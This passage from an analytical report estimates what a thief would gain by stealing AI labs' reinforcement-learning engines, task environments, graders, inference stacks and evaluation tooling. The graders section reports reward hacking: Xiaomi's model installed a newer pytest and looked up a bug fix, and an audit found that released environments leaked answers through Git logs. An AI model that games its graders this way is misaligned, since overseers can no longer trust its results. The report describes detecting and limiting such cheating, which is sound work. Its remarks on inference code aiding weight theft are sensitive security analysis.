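*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolated the effect of this mismatch by training a 30-billion-parameter model twice, once with vLLM and once with a generator that matched the trainer exactly. The vLLM run improved at first, then began to fail after step 280. Its score on held-out tasks fell from 0.293 to 0.067, while the matched run reached 0.534.

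Developers have published several remedies, most of which *FP8-RL* (2026) lists:

- Truncated importance sampling caps extreme ratios, and masked versions drop the unreliable tokens or whole attempts. The team behind *P1-VL* (2026), a model for physics olympiad problems, took a masked version from another group's work.
- Routing replay records which experts the generator chose and makes the trainer use the same ones. Xiaomi does this, and also replays the list of candidate tokens from which the generator picked.
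- Higher precision reduces the rounding error. One fix uses 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer only.
- Matched low-level code makes the two engines produce identical results, usually at some cost in speed.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the numerical part as roughly constant during training and the lag as changing. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch itself grows as training becomes unstable, and reports that lowering the learning rate when answers suddenly get longer controls it. Both remedies are public, so a thief can try them without resolving the disagreement.

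### Free frameworks and rented training

At least seven free frameworks handle the whole reinforcement-learning loop. They all connect a separate trainer and generator, and differ mainly in the engines they support and the work they suit best. FSDP and DeepSpeed in the table are free programs that split a model across chips.

| Framework | Main developer | Trainer and generator | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
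| verl | ByteDance | FSDP or Megatron, with vLLM or SGLang | General use, many algorithms |
| slime | Z.ai and Tsinghua University | Megatron with SGLang | Large mixture-of-experts models |
| OpenRLHF | Open-source community | DeepSpeed with vLLM | Ease of use |
| AReaL | Ant Group and Tsinghua University | FSDP or Megatron, with SGLang or vLLM | Fully asynchronous training |
| SkyRL | University of California, Berkeley | FSDP or Megatron, with vLLM | Long tasks that use tools |
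| prime-rl | Prime Intellect | FSDP with vLLM | Asynchronous training, shared environments |
| NeMo RL | Nvidia | PyTorch or Megatron-Core, with vLLM | Large Nvidia clusters |

A developer can also rent the engine through Tinker, a service from the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Customers write the training loop and graders on their own computers, and the company runs the computation on its chips. Tinker trains a small set of add-on weights for a downloadable model, which is cheaper than training all of the model's weights. A state-backed developer might not want to show its work to an American company, but for a small group the service removes most of the reason to steal engine code.

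Published runs have also become much larger. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning. Xiaomi's $2.6 million would buy 1.3 million chip-hours at $2 each. Beam's four weeks on 10,500 chips come to about 7 million chip-hours, which appears to make it the largest openly documented run. However, Xiaomi released more of what another developer would need to repeat its work.

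Xiaomi built its system on SGLang and Megatron but still had to write much of its own code for scheduling tasks and moving data. Even then, it had several problems. One agent harness began producing attempts less than half as long as those from the others, which made the scheduler's memory estimates inaccurate. At another point, one group of chips received over 30 times the average number of tokens and ran out of memory. A lab's engine code might have prevented such failures, and it would be more valuable to a developer training on several kinds of task at once than to one training only on mathematics. But Xiaomi has now released its framework, so the publicly available alternatives include code from a trillion-parameter run.

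Some of the fixes are also very short. In one trial the router drifted, and after 20 steps 22% of the experts in one layer were nearly idle. Xiaomi fixed this by freezing the router, a change as small as Marin's addition of QK-Norm.

### DAPO and the missing details

DeepSeek explained GRPO when it described its R1 reasoning models in January 2025, but it did not release its training code or data. Many of the groups that tried to reproduce the results fell short. *DAPO* (2025), by a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the clearest measure of what was missing.

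The team started from Qwen2.5-32B, a downloadable base model from Alibaba that DeepSeek had also used in one of its experiments. DeepSeek's version scored 47 on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. With plain GRPO, the team scored 30. It then added five techniques one after another:

| Technique | What it changes | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | | 30 | |
| Overlong filtering | Ignores answers cut off at the length limit, which had counted as wrong | 36 | 6 |
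| Clip-Higher | Lets unlikely tokens become more likely faster | 38 | 2 |
| Soft overlong punishment | Penalizes answers gradually as they approach the limit | 41 | 3 |
| Token-level loss | Gives every token equal weight, where GRPO gives every answer equal weight | 42 | 1 |
| Dynamic sampling | Replaces problems that the model always or never solves | 50 | 8 |

The final model beat DeepSeek's with half as many training steps. None of the techniques is long or difficult. Clip-Higher, for example, raises one limit from 0.2 to 0.28. Under the old limit, a token with a probability of 1% could rise only to 1.2% in an update, so the model soon stopped generating unusual approaches.

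Someone who knew the published method but not the details therefore got less than two-thirds of DeepSeek's score. The 17-point gap may overstate the effect of the missing settings, because the two teams may also have used different problems. The gain from each technique also depends on the order in which the team added them. Still, changes to the recipe alone raised the score from 30 to 50 with the same model, framework and data, which is strong evidence that a stolen reinforcement-learning recipe could have been valuable in January 2025.

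DeepSeek's tricks would not have stayed valuable for long. Another team's paper came out on 17 March, about two months after DeepSeek's, and the team released its code, built on verl, along with 17,000 problems. The team may not have found the same tricks, but a thief cares more about the score than about how DeepSeek reached it.

### The ceiling and the speed

DAPO showed that details mattered in one run of moderate size. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied which details still matter as runs grow. They used more than 400,000 chip-hours, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model learning mathematics, and fitted each run with a curve:

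R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

*R* is the share of held-out problems the model solves after *C* chip-hours, and *R_0* is its starting value. *A* is the ceiling that *R* approaches with unlimited computation. *C_mid* is the number of chip-hours at which the model has made half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve climbs.

Two recipes can perform similarly early in training but have different ceilings. DAPO's loss function (the formula that turns scores into updates) had a much lower ceiling than two newer ones. Using 32-bit numbers in the last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and larger batches, longer answers and a larger model also raised it. Letting the generators work continuously, with the trainer up to eight steps ahead, mainly helped the model reach its ceiling sooner. Most choices about how to average and normalize the scores also mainly affected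 how soon the model reached its ceiling.

A compute multiplier understates the value of a stolen technique that raises the level at which performance plateaus. The multiplier assumes that a developer without the technique could get the same result by spending more, but if the developer's recipe levels off at 0.52, no amount of spending will get it to 0.55. A technique that affects only speed is easier to price. In the combined recipe, going back to DAPO's loss lowered *B* from 2.01 to 1.77. With the same midpoint, the version with DAPO's loss would need 16% more computation to make 90% of the possible gain.

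The results also suggest that single techniques are poor targets. When Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices and then reversed them one at a time, the ceiling barely moved. Even reversing the 32-bit fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although the fix still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model. Stealing one of these fixes could help a thief with a weak recipe a lot, but would probably add very little to a good recipe.

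The team confirmed its final recipe, ScaleRL, with a run of 100,000 chip-hours, after predicting the outcome from the first 50,000. Developers can't forecast nearly as far ahead in reinforcement learning as in pretraining, where Marin predicted a run's final loss using 1/300 of its computation. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that forecasts for mathematics were reliable up to about twice the computation already spent, but that forecasts for coding and planning were less reliable. It also points out that most runs never reach the plateau, so a simpler curve without a ceiling often fits equally well.

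This makes a lab's records of its largest runs more valuable. A developer planning a $100 million run might have to spend $50 million before it could trust a forecast of the result. With another lab's logs at that scale, it could learn much earlier that a recipe was going to level off. Public research is starting to address related decisions. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) studies how to divide a fixed budget between model size, attempts, updates and grading, and *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) studies the share spent on generating attempts. But the ScaleRL experiments covered mostly mathematics, and labs now train heavily on long software and office tasks, for which open records are much scarcer.

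### Environments and graders

The engine is useless without tasks. A lab's library of RL environments includes copies of software projects, imitation websites and simulated offices, each with tasks and graders. The library may sit in the same repositories as the engine, but it is a separate asset with its own market.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at labs and environment companies and report that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, though a complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000 and a good imitation of a product like Slack costs about $300,000, but one copy can support hundreds of tasks.

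Estimates of total spending vary widely. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments over the next year, enough to buy a million tasks at $1,000 each. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts Anthropic's actual spending on coding and computer-use environments at only tens of millions of dollars a year, with three- to fivefold growth expected into 2026. Wing VC's figure is an investor's estimate and covers only part of the market, but it is for contracts rather than spending under discussion.

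Labs pay four to five times as much for a task if the vendor agrees not to sell it to anyone else. Part of that premium compensates the vendor for lost sales, and the rest is about the closest thing there is to a market price for keeping a lab asset secret. If a shared task costs $1,000 and an exclusive one costs $4,500, a leak could cost the owner most of the $3,500 premium, while the thief saves only the $1,000 price of a similar shared task.

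Graders are probably the hardest part to replace. A model trained on a faulty grader learns to exploit the fault, which researchers call reward hacking. When Xiaomi's model had to fix a bug in an old version of pytest, a program for testing software, it installed a newer version and looked up the fix. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that Xiaomi then ran each test suite eight times to check that the results were stable, had a second model check whether passing answers deserved to pass, and had an agent look for exploits until it found no more. During the final run, graders confirmed cheating in fewer than 2% of attempts.

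A good grader also helps a lab avoid wasting money on training. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from the environment company Mechanize that labs spend about $2,400 on computation for each task, more than most tasks cost to make. At that rate, a developer with 20,000 tasks would spend $48 million, and if a third of the graders were faulty, $16 million could be wasted. The records of which tasks a lab rejected, and why, could therefore be worth nearly as much as the tasks.

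Xiaomi released about 7,000 tasks: 3,000 in software engineering, 2,000 in web design, and 1,000 each in computer security and office work. At the usual prices, they would cost between $1.4 million and $14 million to commission. Xiaomi trained a 9-billion-parameter model on them, and it improved on all 11 tests reported. Its score on Terminal Bench 2.1, which involves working at a command line, rose from 37.1 to 52.8. Prime Intellect runs a public hub with many more environments.

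Quality is the main weakness of the open collections. CMLKevin and Sun (2026) report in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that two-thirds of Xiaomi's released environments leaked information through their Git logs, which record changes to a project. This seems to conflict with Xiaomi's statement that it removed all later changes from each project's history. The pair hope to audit environments for Chinese labs, so they have some interest in finding faults, and their post does not break the figure down. If they are even roughly right, a lab's well-tested environments would be worth considerably more than a free collection of the same size.

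Much of this material is also for sale. *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that American vendors supply some environments to Chinese labs, the six largest of which spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. That figure covers all kinds of training data. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, it comes from two entrepreneurs who relied on estimates by Tencent and ByteDance executives, so it is rough. Dagher argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (2026) that the United States should use existing law to stop the sales. If it did, stolen environments would become more valuable to Chinese developers.

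### How quickly a library runs out

Tasks wear out as the model improves. If a model solves a task with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *n* attempts contains both successes and failures, and so teaches it something, is

U = 1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

With 16 attempts, *U* is 28% for a task that the model solves 2% of the time, close to 100% for one it solves half the time, 81% at a success rate of 90% and 15% at a success rate of 99%. In the DAPO run, the share of problems that the model always solved kept growing throughout training. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped any problem once the model solved it 90% of the time. People interviewed by Barber and Denain suggested moving on at around 70%. A task at that level can still teach the model something, so the interviewees presumably think harder tasks are a better use of the chips.

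A single model generation can make much of a library of training tasks too easy to be useful. Xiaomi's previous large model scored 19.0 on DeepSWE and zero on the company's own security test, and the new one scored 71.9 and 80.2. These are test results, but training tasks of similar difficulty would also have gone from very hard to mostly solved. A rival at the frontier might get only one generation's use out of a stolen library. A developer a year behind could use it for longer if it included enough easier tasks for its model to start on.

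### Is this the code most worth stealing?

Reinforcement-learning code may be the most valuable code to steal, because labs have gained so much from reinforcement learning and published so little about it. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came from later training alone. But OpenAI also increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. The gains show that this stage of training is important, but not how much came from secret code and how much from extra chips.

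The argument against this code being worth much to a thief is that others have caught up quickly. Within two months of DeepSeek's paper, a competing team had published a better recipe, and within nine months Khatri and colleagues had published a more scalable one. By October 2026, Xiaomi's model had scored 71.9 on DeepSWE, close to Claude Opus 5 (74.0) and GPT-5.6 Sol (73.0). It remained well behind on some harder tests, such as ExploitBench, where it scored 47.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

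The second argument is convincing for the engine and the basic recipe. Xiaomi used free engines and mostly published algorithms. It could not get its tasks the same way. It built many itself, licensed others from vendors, collected real requests from its own programmers, and released only part of the result. Open replication has therefore reduced the value of the engine far more than the value of the task library.

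For a rival lab, the best targets are probably the hard tasks a lab has built in-house, their graders, and the logs of its largest runs. Barber and Denain found that labs build environments themselves partly to keep their training priorities confidential and partly because they know some fields, such as AI research, better than any vendor. No vendor sells those environments, and a rival could also learn from them which skills the lab intends to train next. A state-backed developer could use more of the library, including the ordinary tasks, but buying similar tasks is easier than stealing them as long as vendors will sell to it. Criminals would have trouble finding a buyer for the engine, though a less scrupulous developer might be interested in a rival's unreleased tasks.

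## Inference stacks

A faster inference stack makes both serving and reinforcement learning cheaper, since generating attempts accounted for about 44% of the cost of Xiaomi's run. The agent harness, which gives a model its tools and memory, is separate software that sends requests to the stack.

### From weights to cheap answers

A model answers a request in two phases. During prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of calculation. During decode, they generate the answer one token at a time, and the main bottleneck is reading the active weights from memory for each token. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* gives the example of eight Nvidia B200 chips, which can together read 64 terabytes a second. The model GLM-5 needs about 21 gigabytes of weights per token at 4-bit precision, so even perfect code could give a single user only about 3,050 tokens a second without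 guessing tokens ahead.

Batching lets the chips read the model's weights once to generate a token for each of many users, but each user gets tokens more slowly. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin system from MLPerf, an industry benchmark. With five requests at a time, the system produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 tokens a second, about 61 times as many, but 32 for each user.

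Memory limits the size of a batch. For each conversation, the chips keep a key-value cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid computing them again. A simple system reserves enough memory for the longest possible answer and wastes most of it. vLLM's PagedAttention instead divides the cache into small pages that can go anywhere in memory. SGLang's RadixAttention lets requests that begin with the same text share one cache. *vLLM vs. SGLang* (Clyburn, 2026) treats these as the engines' defining techniques.

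Prefill and decode also interfere with each other, since a long new prompt can interrupt the answers the chips are already generating. Large systems therefore run the two phases on separate groups of chips. The prefill group builds the cache and sends it to the decode group.

Spreading a model's experts over many chips leaves each chip more room for caches, which allows larger batches. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that adding machines this way raises the output of each machine as well as the total. Some experts are used far more than others, so a load balancer copies those onto several chips.

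Guessing tokens ahead, as Beam does, is called speculative decoding. If the system makes *k* guesses before each pass of the large model, each guess is right with probability *a*, and the system discards everything after the first wrong one, the average number of tokens per pass is

N = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

Guessing three tokens ahead, with a 70% chance of each guess being right, gives about 2.5 tokens per pass instead of one. The benefit shrinks in large batches, when the chips have little spare capacity for checking guesses. Low-precision arithmetic helps more directly, by reducing the data needed for each token. Going from 8 bits per weight to 4 cuts what GLM-5 needs from 42 gigabytes per token to 21, though rounding the weights too coarsely makes the answers worse.

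### The cost of a million tokens

If *n* chips rent for *p* dollars an hour each and together generate *R* tokens a second, a million tokens cost

c = (p × n × 1,000,000) / (3,600 × R)

A server with eight H100 chips costs $16 an hour at $2 per chip-hour. In May 2025 the SGLang team ran DeepSeek-V3 on such a server at 22,282 output tokens a second, or $0.20 per million tokens. The team's earlier setup was 5.2 times slower, so its tokens cost $1.04 per million.

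These figures cover only decode, and prefill cost the team about another $0.085 per million prompt tokens. The decode figures also depend on how long users will wait. At 22,282 tokens a second, each user got about 11 tokens a second, which is tolerable for reading but slow for an agent that has to write a long program.

### DeepSeek's disclosure and SGLang's reproduction

In early 2025, DeepSeek gave away much of its serving technology. DeepSeek's *open infra index* lists the components, including the load balancer for experts and a file system that also stores caches. DeepSeek then described the complete system on 1 March, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*.

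The description included figures for a day of real traffic. DeepSeek AI Insights' translation, *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), says the service used an average of 227 servers, each with eight H800 chips. It processed 608 billion prompt tokens, 56% of them from the cache, and generated 168 billion tokens. At $2 per chip-hour, the day cost $87,072, or $0.52 per million output tokens, including the cost of processing the prompts. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) adds that the same traffic would have brought in $562,027 if DeepSeek had charged its R1 price for every token.

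The SGLang team published its reproduction on 5 May, 65 days after the description. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes the work, which used 96 H100 chips across 12 servers. The table compares the results with DeepSeek's production figures and a separate performance profile DeepSeek had released.

| Phase | System | Prompt or context length | Tokens per second per server |
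|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | DeepSeek, production, without cached tokens | Varied | 32,206 |
| Prefill | DeepSeek, profile | 4,096 | 62,713 |
| Prefill | SGLang, measured | 4,096 | 50,302 |
| Prefill | SGLang, simulated perfect balance between experts | 4,096 | 59,337 |
| Decode | DeepSeek, production | 4,989 on average | 14,800 |
| Decode | DeepSeek, profile | 4,096 | 18,598 |
| Decode | SGLang, measured | 2,000 | 22,282 |
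| Decode | SGLang, simulated speculative decoding | 4,000 | 17,373 |

DeepSeek's profile is the fairest comparison because real traffic rises and falls. In prefill, SGLang was 20% slower than the profile, or about 5% slower in a simulation with perfect balance. In decode it was 6.6% slower, but that figure is also simulated because the team had not fully integrated speculative decoding. It added dummy work to imitate the extra load and assumed that 70% of guesses would be right. SGLang's measured decode result looks better than DeepSeek's partly because the contexts were half as long, and users got tokens at about half the speed DeepSeek's customers did.

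The hardware differed too. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which made its task harder. But SGLang ran decode on nine servers, while DeepSeek's profile used 16, and spreading experts works better with more machines.

The 65 days are probably the most important number for a thief. Suppose someone had stolen the code just before DeepSeek published anything, and ran a service as large as DeepSeek's. Nine weeks of traffic would have cost $5.7 million with DeepSeek's code. SGLang's earlier setup was 5.2 times slower in decode and up to 3.3 times slower in prefill, so the same traffic would have cost roughly $19 million to $29 million. The theft would have saved $13 million to $24 million. By May, stealing the original would have gained a thief only the remaining 6% or so, about $2 million a year at that scale.

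The 65 days are a poor guide to how long it would take to reproduce the inference stack of a lab that publishes nothing. DeepSeek had already released the program that moves tokens between experts, the program that multiplies the experts' matrices, and the load balancer, all tested in production. In SGLang's tests, the load balancer alone made decode 2.5 times as fast. The SGLang team also had help from engineers at Nvidia, LinkedIn and elsewhere. It mostly had to fit DeepSeek's programs together, and a team without those programs would have needed longer.

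Developers who could buy Nvidia's GB200 chips soon had little reason to care about the 6% gap in the code. Six weeks later, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reported 2.7 times as many output tokens per chip on the GB200 as on the H100.

### Open serving software in 2026

A thief can now choose from several free systems. vLLM, SGLang and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM are engines that run a model. Nvidia's Dynamo coordinates these engines across many machines and sends each request to a suitable one. Nvidia's *Running DeepSeek-R1 Disaggregated with WideEP on H100s* provides a sample Dynamo configuration based on the SGLang reproduction.

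SemiAnalysis runs the most detailed independent comparison. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracked one large model's performance for six weeks after its release. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) replayed 393 recorded coding sessions from SemiAnalysis staff on several models and chips.

| Software | DeepSeek-V4-Pro on its release day | Agent workloads, August 2026 |
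|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Worked on Nvidia chips | Close to TensorRT-LLM on MiniMax M3, with a faster first token |
| SGLang | Worked on Nvidia chips | Over 20 times faster on Nvidia chips than on AMD's for Qwen3.5, at one speed per user |
| TensorRT-LLM | Failed | Best on MiniMax M3 |
| Dynamo | Ran vLLM across a GB200 rack | Part of Nvidia's best setups for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though its router could become a bottleneck |

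No engine was best everywhere. TensorRT-LLM failed because its code fixed one dimension of the model at 4,096, but in V4-Pro that dimension was 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the error message without fixing the cause, and for over a week the engine produced corrupted answers without crashing.

The public code improves quickly. On B200 chips, vLLM's output per megawatt rose about 1.7-fold in the six weeks after V4-Pro came out, from software alone. NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* reports that Nvidia's software raised throughput on an older DeepSeek model 2.77-fold in six months on the same chips. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports a gain of up to 1.6-fold over the next round, which lasted about half a year. At the rates in those two reports, public software would take between two and a half and five months to overtake a stolen stack that was 1.5 times as efficient.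 Progress is usually fastest when a chip or model is new, so an advantage on older hardware might last longer.

In October 2026 DeepSeek released its production framework, DeepInfer, as Riley (2026) reported in *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services*. Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption* (2026) reports DeepSeek's statement that one cluster running it handles 155 trillion tokens a day. That is 200 times the traffic DeepSeek disclosed for its whole service in 2025, although for a different model. DeepSeek also promised to release the inference code for its future models. A thief who wants a serving system that works at very large scale can therefore download one. American labs may have better code, but they have published too little to show by how much.

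### Running a stolen model

Efficient serving matters most to someone who has a good model and too few chips to run it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) considers what would happen if labs stopped increasing training compute and let models use much more computation on each task. In one example, training stays at the level of GPT-4 while the computation per task grows a hundredfold. Stolen weights would save the thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which Ord says is falling about fourfold a year. A thief who used the model on anything like the scale of today's leading models would spend far more running it.

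Ord doesn't discuss serving code, but better serving code reduces the inference cost that remains. Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference compute improves a model about as much as a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in pretraining compute. By this rule, code that generates *m* times as many tokens on the same chips would be worth as much as multiplying pretraining compute by *m*^0.7. A 1.5-fold speedup would be equivalent to 1.3 times the pretraining compute, and SGLang's 5.2-fold speedup to 3.2 times. Ord warns against relying too heavily on the rule, because extra inference helps much more with mathematics and programming than with some other tasks.

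Only half of Ord's scenario has happened. Training costs kept rising after GPT-4's $78 million, and by 2025 Amodei was talking about runs approaching $10 billion, so stolen weights still save a thief a lot of money. But models now use far more inference than they did. In the coding sessions that Quilici and colleagues replayed on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, half of all requests had more than 88,000 input tokens.

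How heavy the running costs are depends on what the thief wants to do. A billion output tokens cost $200 at $0.20 per million and about $1,000 with SGLang's earlier setup. Even if a stolen frontier model cost ten times as much to run, a criminal group or a small intelligence unit could afford it and would not need better serving code. Better code would matter to a thief who wants to serve millions of people, run thousands of agents or train further models.

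A state-backed developer with 10,000 chips is the clearest example of a thief who would benefit from a stolen inference stack. If the stolen code were 1.5 times as efficient as the developer's own, using it would be like adding 5,000 chips. That would be worth about $88 million a year at $2 per chip-hour, and perhaps more if the developer could not buy more chips. A rival lab would gain less, because it already has a stack built around its own models.

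The lab's code would be worth more to a thief who also had the lab's weights. Public engines support published designs, but someone would have to add support for a secret one. Adding good support can take time even when the design is published. On the day DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out, AMD's MI355X chips gave each user one or two tokens a second. AMD's engineers raised throughput more than a hundredfold in under a month, mostly by replacing slow general-purpose kernels (small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip) with proper ones. A thief without the code would also have trouble spotting mistakes. TensorRT-LLM's users could compare its corrupted answers with those from a working engine, whereas someone who had only the weights might conclude that the model was worse than expected.

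### Code that fits one chip

A chip-limited thief probably has different chips from the lab, which is an argument against valuing this code highly. TileRT is an extreme example of specialized code. It compiles an entire model into one continuous program for Nvidia chips, and on eight B200s it gave a single user 340 tokens a second, compared with a previous best of 181. But in August 2026 the public version supported only GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and served one request at a time. SemiAnalysis notes that changing a model's attention design can invalidate much of the program's schedule. AI agents speed up routine tuning, but larger redesigns still need experts.

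Ordinary kernels have the same weakness to a lesser degree. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* found that Nvidia's older Hopper chips ran Kimi K3 badly because nobody had written kernels for that combination. Huawei's Ascend chips differ even more from the hardware American stacks are written for, since they have separate cores for matrix and vector calculations, each running its own code. A thief with Ascend chips would have to rewrite most of an American stack's low-level code.

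Free code for the chips that Chinese developers can get has improved a lot. One of these is the H20, a slower Nvidia chip made to comply with American export rules. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) describes how Ant Group tuned DeepSeek-R1 for the H20 and reached 5,700 output tokens a second per server. That is only a quarter of the H100 result, though the prompts were longer, and the tuning is public. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes similar tuning for the newer model, even though the H20 cannot do 4-bit arithmetic directly.

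Huawei supported DeepSeek-V4 from the day it was released, and part of DeepSeek's own service has run on Huawei chips since then. Only Nvidia's software worked with V3 and R1 at release. SGLang publishes settings for running R1 on Huawei's Ascend chips, and DeepInfer supports both Nvidia and Huawei chips. For a developer with Ascend chips, these are likely to be more useful than anything it could steal from an American lab.

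Some parts of a stack do transfer, because the code that decides which machine gets a request and which caches to keep depends less on the chip. Quilici and colleagues report that several fixes to Dynamo's router changed throughput by double-digit percentages. A state-backed developer that rented Nvidia chips abroad could also use the lab's kernels unchanged. Ord's argument therefore supports the view that good serving code is highly valuable in general, but that a particular lab's code is worth much less to the thief who most needs it.

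The direct value of a stolen inference stack is probably a few million dollars for most large developers, and it would fade within months. It could reach tens of millions for a developer that has many chips of the type the lab uses, particularly if that developer had also stolen the weights.

### Knowledge of the system that holds the weights

The inference stack also has indirect value, because understanding its flaws would help a thief steal the model weights later. The stack loads the weights onto every serving machine, often at several sites, and answers requests from the public. RAND's 2024 study of model weights lists weaknesses in machine-learning software among the ways to steal them.

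Inference code could easily be worth more as a help in stealing model weights than its direct value. Suppose a model's weights are worth $1 billion to a state, and a copy of the inference code raises the state's chance of stealing them by one percentage point. The code is then worth $10 million for this purpose alone. The one-point figure is an illustration, as nobody has published an estimate. The actual increase could be close to zero if the lab's other defences hold, or much higher if they depend on the code being secret.

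The files with indirect value also differ from those with direct value. A program that copies weights between machines may reveal much more about a lab's security than its fastest kernel does. Theft adds more when more of the code is private. Anyone can study vLLM for flaws, including people who report them, so a lab that builds on it loses little secrecy when a thief copies the public part, but fewer outsiders have read the lab's own additions.

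The computation that most of an inference stack would save a thief justifies only the protection a company gives to ordinary trade secrets. There is a stronger case for protecting the parts that store, load and move the weights almost as well as the weights themselves, even if their code would not make any model run faster. The same applies to the description of a secret model's architecture, because a thief who had the weights would need it to run the model.

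## Evaluation tooling

Evaluation tooling has very good free substitutes, but the same repository can hold records that a thief would struggle to get any other way. It usually contains four things:

- The runner is the program that gives a model its tasks, records what the model does and adds up the scores.
- The test set is the tasks themselves, with any answers. Labs keep some test sets private.
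- The graders resemble those in reinforcement learning, but their scores go to researchers and don't change the weights.
- The stored results are the scores and transcripts of the models the lab has tested, including models it never released.

Petri is a free tool from Anthropic that tests AI models for behaviour such as deceiving users. One model, the auditor, plays the user for up to 30 turns, and another judges the conversation. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 seeds (short scenarios for the auditor to act out) and 38 dimensions for the judge to score. The program writes its results to a separate folder, and a user can replace the scenarios or the scoring without changing the code that runs the tests.

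### Small tests for large decisions

Much testing happens before a lab has a finished model, in small trials like those Reflection ran for Beam. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how often such trials pick the right dataset for a larger model. They trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starting points for each. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the small models picked the same winner as the largest ones:

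decision accuracy = pairs with the same winner at both sizes / all pairs

Results from models with 150 million parameters identified the right dataset in about 240 of the 300 possible pairs of 25 datasets. These models need about 2% of the computation of the largest models.

The choice of test matters a great deal. ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, gave consistent predictions with a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for the largest models, while BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, was almost useless until the models were full-size. The choice of score also matters, because a small model may give the right answer a higher probability than before but still get the question wrong, and a count of right answers misses that improvement. Using the probabilities, Magnusson and colleagues could predict over 80% of the winners on several tests with 0.01% of the computation.

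If these fractions held for a $200 million run, which is far larger than any the study tested, comparing 25 datasets would cost $100 million with trials at 2% of the run's computation, and $500,000 with trials at 0.01%. Knowing which score to trust in the cheaper trials could therefore be worth much more than the program that computes it.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, offer a way to tell which tests to trust. Signal is the gap between the best and worst models on a test. Noise is how much one model's score varies between checkpoints near the end of training. They divide each by the average score, so that tests with different scales are comparable, and then take the ratio:

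signal-to-noise ratio = relative gap between models / relative variation within one model

If models trained on different datasets score between 30 and 36, and a single model's score typically varies by 0.5, the ratio of the range to this noise is about 12. If they score between 30 and 31, the ratio is about 2, and the lab has learned little about which dataset is better. Across the tests in the study, the ratio explained about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy.

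A thief can get results at this scale for free, because Heineman and colleagues released 900,000 of them, from models with up to 32 billion parameters. Even repeating the 75 largest runs in *DataDecide* would take about 33,000 H100 hours at Olmo 3's training speed, which would cost about $66,000 at $2 an hour.

A frontier lab's stored results are much harder to replace than its runner, because a thief could recreate them only by training the models again. The public results are a limited guide at frontier scale. Magnusson and colleagues chose tests that suit small models and say that developers aiming at larger ones would need others. There is much less public evidence on which low-compute tests predict whether a model will be good at long software tasks.

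A state-backed developer short of chips would again gain the most, but it would also need the records of how the lab trained each model. Without them, a table of scores for 400 models with internal code names would reveal little. Criminals might prefer the transcripts, since a lab might pay to keep an unreleased model's worst behaviour out of the news.

### Free runners

Some organisations have replaced their own evaluation runner with a free one, which is good evidence that a stolen runner would be worth little. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect, a free evaluation framework, in May 2024. AISI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, retired its in-house framework after a three-month trial of Inspect. Apollo said Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". The evaluation group METR built its own platform on Inspect.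 Husain (2025), in *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, names Anthropic, DeepMind and Grok among Inspect's users.

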